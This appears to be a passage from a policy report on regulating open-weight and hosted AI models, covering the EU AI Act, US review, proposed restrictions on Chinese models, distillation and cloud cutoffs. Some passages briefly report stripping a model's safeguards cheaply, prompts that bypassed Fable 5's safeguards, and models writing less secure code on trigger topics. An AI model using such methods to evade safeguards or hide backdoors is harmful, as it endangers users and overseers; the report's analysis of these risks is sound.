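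The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, although the developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

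Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is at about half the threshold. K3 is probably above it, because it needs about 6.2 × 10²³ operations per trillion training tokens and would reach the threshold at 16 trillion tokens, roughly as many as Moonshot used for the smaller K2. K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption anyway, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission.

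The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply. It notes that open-weight models are hard to monitor once released, and emphasises safeguards before release and warnings to downstream users about risks.

The rules cover developers outside Europe if they place a model on the EU market, which includes offering it for download. A non-European developer of a systemic-risk model must also appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Moonshot would have reason to comply if it wanted to keep selling to European customers, but a developer with no European business could ignore the fine. A recall order would work against a closed model, but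 for published weights it could at most remove the official download and stop cooperative hosts from serving the model.

The Lyon company would find the Act much harder to avoid because its staff and bank accounts are in France. It could face a costly safety assessment before publishing a model, while a Chinese rival released a similar one without an assessment. Enforcing the rules against foreign developers who sell in Europe would reduce that disadvantage, but it would not affect developers who don't sell there.

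### Review in the United States

Government review of AI models before release is officially voluntary in the United States. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework giving the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, but explicitly created no licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, nonetheless concludes that the country has a licensing system in practice. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences before giving any foreign person access to its two strongest models.

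A licence requirement of that kind would restrict an open-weight developer even more. Anthropic could in principle have separated its American customers from the rest, but it could not do so quickly, so it had to disable the models for everyone. A company that publishes weights makes them available to every foreign person. If the Commerce Department applied the same requirement to the next version of Amazon's Ergo, Amazon would need a licence to publish the weights.

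Foreign developers are mostly beyond the reach of this system. CAISI can test their models without permission once the models are available, as it did by downloading GLM-5.2's weights. But if the results for K3 had been alarming, neither CAISI nor AISI could have made Moonshot wait. The US government could have put pressure on American hosts or on Moonshot's access to American technology. This might have worked as a threat, but it would not have recovered any copies.

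CAISI's stability is another concern. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China's Communist Party, complained that CAISI had lost two leaders since April, one of them after four days. The letter also cited reports that CAISI had been unable to publish some of its assessments. CAISI did publish an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, but a developer deciding whether to submit a model needs to know that the office and its rules will be the same in a month.

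Only China's government can directly order Moonshot or Z.ai to hold back a model. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that China's rules for generative AI services covered both open and closed models, but focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights rather than dangerous capabilities. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that some Chinese developers take those capabilities seriously. But Z.ai chose the length of the delay, and no Western regulator could have extended it.

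## Chinese open-weight models and proposals to restrict them

The US government can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights, but it can try to restrict what Americans do with them. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China argued for such restrictions in a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. They compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

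The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than network equipment, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They seem right about this, but network equipment depends on its maker for updates, any of which could introduce something harmful, while a downloaded model can run without further contact with its developer.

### The committees' findings

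The committees began in April by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted agencies, AI developers and researchers. They reached five findings, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the main figures behind them:

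1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track because a download requires no contract. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site over the preceding year.
2. Companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.
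3. Much of the apparent progress in China rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help by selling training data to Chinese laboratories.
4. The Chinese state supports open release as a way to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for it.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss ways in which they behave differently.

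The evidence on use and price is strong. Downloads overstate how much companies rely on a model, but spending also favors Chinese models, which receive about nine-tenths of American enterprise spending on open models, according to Menlo Ventures. The ranking is already out of date because Amazon published Ergo 11 days after the report.

The committees also looked at what the Chinese military buys. In July it invited bids for a cyber training centre and required bidders to include DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees pointed out that major American companies use some of the same model families. These requirements show that the models are useful to the Chinese military, but shared use of a model family doesn't show that the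 military can reach the copies in American data centres.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

| Company | Chinese model | Who ran it | Payment to the Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | Service providers with servers in the US | None |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | DoorDash covered the computing and serving costs | None |
| Anysphere | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2 | Fireworks AI, an American host | Not disclosed |

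Airbnb uses one Qwen model in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Both run on American infrastructure, so Airbnb doesn't have to send customer data to Alibaba. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

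Price alone may not explain Airbnb's choice. If each exchange and each summary took 5,000 tokens, the company would use 1.65 billion tokens a day. At Menlo's average prices, a year's tokens would cost about $78,000 with open models and $420,000 with closed ones. Airbnb could easily afford the difference, which is probably less than it would cost to redo the customisation and test a replacement.

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It counted a model family as being in "non-trivial" use once computing and serving costs reached $5,000, so the 25 families that met this threshold cost at least $125,000 in total, a small sum for a company of its size. Replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but DoorDash could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Fortune (2026)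 reports that DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use Chinese models for routine analysis. If other companies are similar, removing Chinese models now would be much easier than removing Huawei's equipment was.

Anysphere is the most awkward of the three cases because it launched Composer 2 under its own name in March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi. The public learned this only after an outside developer noticed. Anysphere's Lee Robinson then said that the base accounted for roughly a quarter of the final model's total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, which would mean Anysphere used about three times as much compute on its own training as Moonshot used on the base. Dataconomy reported that a co-founder called the omission "a miss".

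In a statement that Willison (2026) preserved, Moonshot replied that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership". Neither company has said whether Moonshot received money. Robinson said Cursor was following the licence. Earlier Kimi licences required large products to display the model's name, so the partnership may have included an exception. Anysphere may not need Kimi much longer, because it is training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

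### Using a service run from China

In late July 2026, nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump and senior officials through the newly formed Little Tech Association. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of broad prohibitions, and for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. The association's director, Harry Godfrey, wanted "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer", The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reported. The right safeguard depends on the harm, and a Chinese-run service, a downloaded Chinese model and a future Chinese release can cause different harms.

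Anyone who uses Moonshot's own chatbot or paid service sends prompts to computers that Moonshot controls. Moonshot could read those prompts, and Chinese law obliges it to support state intelligence work even if its servers are in another country. The arrangements the committees described at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere did not send prompts this way. The committees acknowledged that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

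A rule against sending sensitive data to Chinese-run services suits this risk, and it would inconvenience users little once a model's weights are public, because they could buy access to the same model from an American host. They would lose a few features, such as image input in the paid version of Qwen3.8-Max, and would sometimes have to wait for the weights to be released, as they did for 11 days with K3.

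### Running Chinese weights on American servers

A file of weights can't send anything to Beijing by itself, because the operator's software supplies the model's input and controls what happens to its output. Any harm has to come through that output, such as insecure code or a slanted answer. An agent with access to a company's network could do more damage, because its software turns the model's output into actions.

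The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. A letter from Sen. Cotton's office makes the much stronger claim that the code is worse whenever the user is American. The researchers' result could reflect deliberate sabotage or an accidental effect of training models to avoid certain topics, and either could leave customers with vulnerable software.

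A company can test for this before it deploys a model by giving the model 1,000 coding tasks, repeating them with a sensitive phrase added, and comparing how many of the programs contain flaws. If the number rose from 100 to 150, the company would have good reason to reject the model or filter out the phrase. But a model would pass the test if its developer had hidden a trigger that no tester guessed.

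Testing therefore can't justify using a Chinese model where one hidden flaw could be catastrophic, such as in the controls of a power grid. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and that proposal fits the risk well. It would be hard to justify the same rule for Airbnb's call summaries. (An American or European model could contain a hidden flaw too, though its developer would be easier to investigate.)

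The chairmen also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and their origins. Cotton warns in his letter that major defence contractors use Cursor to write software for the Department of War. A bill of materials would have shown those contractors that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, but they would still have had to test the finished product to find out whether any unwanted behaviour survived Anysphere's additional training.

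The committees list criminal misuse among the risks of Chinese models. They report that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are stronger evidence of real harm than anyone had publicly produced for GLM-5.3. But preventing companies such as Airbnb from using Qwen would not protect banks from these attacks, and criminals who already break hacking laws would not obey a ban on downloads.

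### Depending on the next Chinese release

A company that builds on Qwen or Kimi depends on the developer to keep publishing new versions on acceptable terms. The Kimi K3 License already requires large hosts to sign an agreement. The chairmen also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) distinguishes the Chinese state's own use of AI systems from the dependence that builds up as Chinese models spread. It warns that this dependence gives Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The leverage is weaker than control over a running service, since American users would keep the copies they have and lose only later improvements if new releases stopped. The harm would depend on whether anyone else offered a comparable model.

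The remedy for this risk is a good alternative. The chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave Congress a similar message in September (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Amazon's Ergo helps, although in early December it was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies can also protect themselves by regularly testing a second model.

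The chairmen fear that Beijing might later cut off access to the models. A ban would cut it off immediately, and could also force companies to delete copies that Beijing has no power to withdraw. A ban now only makes sense if switching will become much harder with time, as it did with Huawei. DoorDash's answers suggest that switching is still easy in most cases, so there is probably time to build alternatives before imposing one.

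The startups may exaggerate in the other direction. Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, predicted that a ban would make hundreds of companies "instantly die". Some might fail, since a small company has fewer engineers than DoorDash and less money for closed models. Those models cost about five times as much per token, based on Menlo's averages. But many companies could move to gpt-oss, Ergo or a Mistral model.

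The startups also make a more convincing argument, reported by The Next Web, that a ban would not stop the models from spreading. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that restrictions would stop American security researchers from examining open weights while leaving the models available to everyone else. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 to test it, so even a strict ban would need an exception for research.

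### The distillation dispute

A developer distils a closed model by sending it a very large number of prompts and training another model on the answers. Worked solutions are especially useful because the new model can learn the intermediate steps. Developers routinely distil their own models, but American developers object to competitors distilling them without permission, through false accounts and proxies that hide who is sending the prompts.

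In April 2026 the White House science office described "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, mostly from China, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted when it opened its investigation. In July the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned Nvidia servers, a separate issue involving chip controls. On 8 September a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA concluded that six leading Chinese developers had run such campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

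American developers hold much of the direct evidence. Their logs can show thousands of accounts sending similar requests, and payment details may connect those accounts to a company. But the logs can't show what the company did with the answers. Moonshot's training data could show that, but Moonshot hasn't published it. The advisory deserves some weight because the three agencies can see intelligence that the public can't, but this also means outsiders can't check it.

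Proof of copying also would not show how much it helped. The committees claim that "much" of China's progress rests on copying, and the best test would be to train two versions of a model, one with the disputed answers and one without. Only the accused developers could do that with their own models. The Wire China notes that K3 overtook Fable 5 on a front-end coding leaderboard within a day of K3's launch. Copying alone is unlikely to produce a model that beats the original, though Moonshot could have started from Fable's answers and improved on them with its own training.

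Moonshot had not responded to Kratsios when The Next Web covered the accusation. DeepSeek answered an earlier allegation about R1 when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that R1's base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. That text could plausibly explain some similarities between models, but not thousands of coordinated accounts.

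American data-labelling firms also reportedly earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories. These are ordinary sales, so measures against false accounts would not affect them. The chairmen want more scrutiny of this trade as well.

The most direct remedy for unauthorised distillation is for the closed model's developer to block it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says that in October Anthropic reported more attempts to distil Claude and stopped users from editing the conversation history, a technique that had helped extract the model's reasoning. Banning Americans from using a distilled model would come too late to prevent the copying. It could reduce the income of the model's developer, but Airbnb and DoorDash were using Chinese models without paying their developers.

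### Legal routes to a restriction

The government has the most freedom over its own purchases. It can refuse to buy products that contain Chinese models and require its contractors to do the same. The Department of War already bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and Cotton has proposed a ban for contractors across the government. The House chairmen would exclude Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process. These rules would not affect a company with no federal business, and a contractor could break them by accident if a supplier hid a model's origin.

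Sanctions could affect more companies. The Commerce Department's Entity List, the milder kind, restricts exports to listed companies. Z.ai is already listed under its other name, Zhipu, but Americans can still download GLM-5.3 because the list does not cover what a company gives away. By mid-October the department had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation, according to Zhou. The Treasury could go further and bar Americans from doing any business with a company. Bessent said in July that the United States could sanction firms that steal American intellectual property.

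Under the ICTS rule, the Commerce Department can also block technology transactions with companies tied to a "foreign adversary". In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Those transactions were easy to identify because Kaspersky sold subscriptions and sent its customers regular updates. A person who downloads free weights may never deal with the developer again.

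Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and an expert on these controls, doubts that courts would let the government prohibit such a download. He suggests that they could treat it as an exempt transfer of information, as Interconnected explains. The exemption comes from the emergency-powers law behind the ICTS rule and most sanctions, which does not let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that limit in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. The government could argue that weights are more like a machine than a book, since people run them rather than read them. The question is open, and the answer could decide whether a president can ban Chinese weights without Congress.

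A hosting contract is much easier to restrict. A large American host needs a signed agreement with Moonshot before it can sell K3, and any revenue share would mean regular payments to a Chinese company. Interconnected points out that nobody could plausibly deny that this is a transaction. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, the host would have to end the agreement and would then have no right under the licence to keep selling K3.

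The same sanctions would affect other users unevenly. A bank that runs K3 on its own server for its employees could probably continue, as could a host with revenue below the licence's threshold, because neither needs an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot is easier to sanction than DeepSeek because it asks larger American hosts for money. Sanctions on DeepSeek would block less, because the MIT licence lets even Amazon host DeepSeek V4 Pro without a contract.

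Congress could pass a law that covers downloads directly. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law against TikTok's Chinese ownership, largely because the app collected data on millions of Americans. That reasoning would support a law against Chinese-run AI services, but it would give much weaker support to a law against weights on an American server, which send no data to China. The government would have to justify that law by citing the risk of hidden flaws, misuse or dependence.

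### What Congress and the White House have done

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in September, would direct the Commerce Department to help American open models by finding out what discourages companies from using them. The department would also have to assess the risks of leading models from foreign adversaries, including censorship and weapons-related capabilities, and publicly compare their cost and performance with those of American models. The bill contains no ban. Justifying one would require this kind of evidence, but the comparison could also encourage companies to choose a Chinese model if it turned out to be cheaper and just as safe.

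Representative Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026. A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee passed it on 1 September and sent it to the full committee, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). Policy Soup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* lists it as still in committee.

A separate bill against distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, got further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April (Congress Docket, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). But bills approved in committee often do not reach a floor vote. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, and none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed both chambers when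 this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

The White House has not taken a consistent position on restricting Chinese models. The Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese developers' software in 2025, according to an Axios report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). In July 2026 a White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration's AI framework then left out open models. The framework relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, which Chinese companies have little reason to offer.

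### Beijing's reasons to support open release, and to limit it

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched K3, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to support open source and called the moment a "rare, historic opportunity", according to The Wire China. China's cabinet, the State Council, had already called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The House chairmen also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen report that state investment funds and subsidised compute help developers survive heavy losses.

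Open release also has benefits inside China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* argues that cheap open models spread through factories, logistics and robotics, and that data from this use helps improve later models. This is plausible, but a factory that runs its own copy doesn't automatically send its data back to the developer. Someone has to collect and share the data, which the Chinese state can arrange better than most.

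Chinese state media present American concern as a fear of competition. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) describes the September bill as a sign of "deep-seated anxiety" in Washington. Tang's *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), in *Science and Technology Daily*, repeats the startups' warning that restrictions would strengthen the leading American AI companies. The startups have their own reasons for giving this warning, though it also suits Beijing.

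Beijing has reasons to share model weights less freely. American companies can turn free Chinese weights into products that compete with Chinese ones, as Anysphere did, and foreign hosts keep most or all of the revenue. A model that can be used to break into American networks can also be used to break into Chinese ones, and neither government can recall it once its weights are public. Xi warned about AI's advance in the same speech in which he praised open source. The Wire China suggests that limits may now be necessary.

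If Beijing imposed limits, it could require a security review before release or let developers publish only their older models. Either would protect its newest technology, but foreign customers would have less reason to build on Chinese models if they expected the best versions to stay in China. Whatever Beijing was considering did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's strongest open-weight model, on 4 November.

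## How governments and cloud providers can cut off or inspect hosted models

The operator of a hosted model can shut it down and controls the hardware that processes every prompt. Anyone who can give the operator orders may therefore be able to stop the service or see what customers sent through it. A downloaded copy of a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro will keep running regardless of what the US or Chinese government decides.

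### Denial and inspection

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) traced both powers to the shape of global networks. Banks, for example, send payment instructions through the messaging service SWIFT because nearly every other bank uses it, so a rival would have to persuade many banks to move at once. Businesses build hubs like this for efficiency rather than for any political purpose, but a government with legal authority over a hub can deny other countries access to it or collect information from whatever passes through. Farrell and Newman call the first the chokepoint effect and the second the panopticon effect.

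Farrell and Newman argue that newcomers mostly connect to the places that already have the most connections. Earlier scholars had expected such imbalances to shrink as more countries developed their own hubs. Farrell and Newman's account better fits the distribution of AI compute, since 72% of recent capacity is in the United States.

Cloud computing differs from SWIFT because a customer can switch providers on its own. The Madrid bank can move its model from an American host to a European one without anyone else having to move, whereas a bank that left SWIFT by itself could no longer reach everyone it wants to pay. The Madrid bank stays with its host mainly because moving costs money and there may be no spare capacity elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues more generally that the power of chokepoints depends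 on switching costs and on how long new capacity takes to build, as well as on market share.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5 from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm, according to Yun (2026) on the company's blog.

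Amazon's researchers found prompts that got around some of Fable's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the problem with senior officials. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) could not establish whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, supplied it with compute and sold access to its models, so a developer's cloud provider can also be the company that reports it to the government.

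In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

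Within hours, AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The regions included Stockholm, so a Swedish company using a Swedish data centre lost the model because of a letter from the US government to Anthropic. Anthropic's older models kept working.

The two sides then disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight K2 family, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but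 if the result is right, the order took a hosted model away from everyone while a model with the same ability remained available outside American control.

On 26 June, a second letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For the next few days, nobody could use Fable 5, although selected American organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

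The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic planned to restore its own services first and the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible", but Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows a developer using Fable through AWS that day.

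According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the restored service had a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests went to an older model. Customers could not keep the version they had used before 12 June.

The case is limited evidence about foreign developers because it concerned closed models from an American company. The Commerce Department gave its order to the developer, and AWS acted at the developer's request. Nobody told a cloud provider to cut off a French company, and the government backed down in under three weeks. Rozenshtein suggests that one reason for restraint was that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

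The case is stronger evidence of how quickly access can be cut off. Customers abroad lost access on a Friday evening without notice. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary continuity plans had not covered this, because the provider had not failed and could not legally restore access. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

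### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export controls traditionally apply to transfers of chips, files or technical knowledge. When someone in Canada uses Fable, they send a prompt and receive an answer, but the weights stay on the server. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department still had the opinions on its website when it sent the June letter.

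The letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology. The other allows licence requirements for items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for restricting Canadians.

The department could argue that answers give away the model's abilities, since a rival can use them to train a similar model, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers a good counterargument. When a foreigner in the United States receives a program in the form that computers run, the rules do not count this as an export of its human-readable source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct that code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not turn every answer into an export. Rozenshtein considers it arguable that some answers, such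 as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology, but the letter named the models, not particular answers.

No court has settled whether the government's legal theory is valid. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore try the same theory again.

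In January 2025, in its final days, the Biden administration had taken the more conventional approach of controlling the weights themselves. Its AI Diffusion rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule also sorted countries into three tiers of access to computing power: 18 close allies had preferential access, countries under arms embargoes had almost none, and the rest faced caps. France was in the top tier and Poland in the middle one, so companies in France would have had an advantage over those in Poland.

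The rule did not restrict open weights. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a file after it is published. Even if K3 had been a closed model, the rule would not have covered it unless Moonshot had trained it on about 160 trillion tokens.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Mayer Brown describes this as a policy of not enforcing the rule and other lawyers call it a rescission, but the effect on developers is the same. The rule would not have cut off Fable's ordinary users, because they never receive its weights.

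### A foreign developer on American machines

The Lyon company rents accelerators from an American cloud provider to train its next model and run its chatbot. The provider or the US government could interfere in several ways, each of which depends on a different legal test.

The simplest way to cut off a hosted model is for the cloud provider to end the customer's contract. If the customer sued, a court would consider whether the customer broke the terms and how much notice the contract requires. In January 2021 AWS suspended the American social network Parler with about a day's warning because of violent posts. Parler argued that it should have had 30 days to fix the problem. A federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, finding that the contract allowed immediate suspension after a breach. Foreign customers face the same risk. In September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad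 Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Neither customer was an AI developer, but in both cases the provider enforced its own terms of service without a government order.

The Lyon company could reduce the damage by negotiating a longer notice period and keeping copies of its work elsewhere. Copying a file the size of K3's weights takes only about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. To continue its work, the company would also need its training data, the saved state of any unfinished training run, and other hardware to run on.

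Sanctions are not negotiable. Under American emergency-powers law, the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, and the Treasury can then forbid Americans to provide services to the people and companies it lists. According to the Harvard Law Review, sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. The exemption for "informational materials" might protect a download of weights, but it would be a poor defence for someone renting an accelerator.

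In the best-documented case of sanctions interrupting a company's cloud service, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, in July 2025, days after the EU sanctioned it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. Microsoft is American and Nayara is Indian, but a provider that does business in many countries may follow the sanctions of any of them. American sanctions on the Lyon company are unlikely while France remains an ally, but the company would have almost no time to react to them.

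A third possibility is to require licences for using chips remotely. Export rules restrict shipments of advanced accelerators, but a customer in France who rents accelerators in Virginia does not import any. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled items, and the department could apply the requirement to particular countries, customers or amounts of compute. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June.

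The government is not known to have refused such a licence to a foreign developer. The June order is the nearest precedent, and it suggests the department might not wait for Congress. The department could send a cloud provider a similar letter naming the developer as a customer. The provider could challenge the letter in court, but the developer's training would stop in the meantime.

### What the provider keeps and who can demand it

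Inspection often begins with the contract. Anthropic requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to bypass the safeguards. According to AWS (2026), Anthropic treats Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever customers use it. *AWS adds Claude Fable 5.1 to Bedrock & AWS platform* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, on Amazon's platform, those rules allow Amazon's staff to review prompts and answers for safety. Eligible customers will be able to keep the data in a cloud environment they control.

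This monitoring can catch attackers, but it also creates a store of information that a government can order a company to hand over. A law firm that sends 1,000 prompts a day could have 30,000 of them on another company's servers at any time.

The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is in another country. Investigators need the appropriate legal order. For the contents of private communications, this is generally a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause of a crime. Intelligence agencies work under separate laws.

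The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American investigators obtained a warrant for the emails in 2013, but Microsoft refused to produce them, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the existing law did not extend abroad. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering the case. The government then got a new warrant under the Act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

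A provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow an order that conflicts with foreign law. The Act offers a specific procedure for this only where the other country has a qualifying agreement with the United States. Otherwise the provider has to persuade the court to give weight to the foreign law under older principles. EU data-protection law restricts transfers in response to foreign orders, so a provider that complies with a US order could break EU law.

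An order to the Lyon company's cloud provider could cover stored conversations, customer records and perhaps the weights of an unreleased model. If the company published the weights, handing them over would do no harm because everyone would already have access to them, but the order could still cover the conversations.

### Why data residency is not enough

Data residency is a guarantee about where a provider stores or processes data. It can reduce delays and help a company comply with local rules. But the "possession, custody, or control" test applies wherever the server is, and AWS's Stockholm customers lost Fable along with everyone else. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, an executive at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened.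 The legal exposure is certain, but such orders for European public data may be very rare.

Storing data locally can even add risk. *Sovereign 2.0* (Stark and Wilkie, 2026) describes how drone strikes in 2026 damaged AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A customer there with a rule against moving data abroad could have been safer from foreign courts but less able to recover from the strikes.

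Customers can protect stored data by encrypting it and keeping the key on their own equipment. A provider that receives an order can then hand over only the encrypted file. This works well for an archive of medical records but less well for a chatbot, because the accelerator ordinarily has to process the unencrypted prompt. Some newer accelerators can isolate that processing from the operator's own administrators, which reduces the exposure if the customer trusts the chip and has set it up correctly. Encryption doesn't stop a provider from closing the account and cutting off the customer's access to the stored files.

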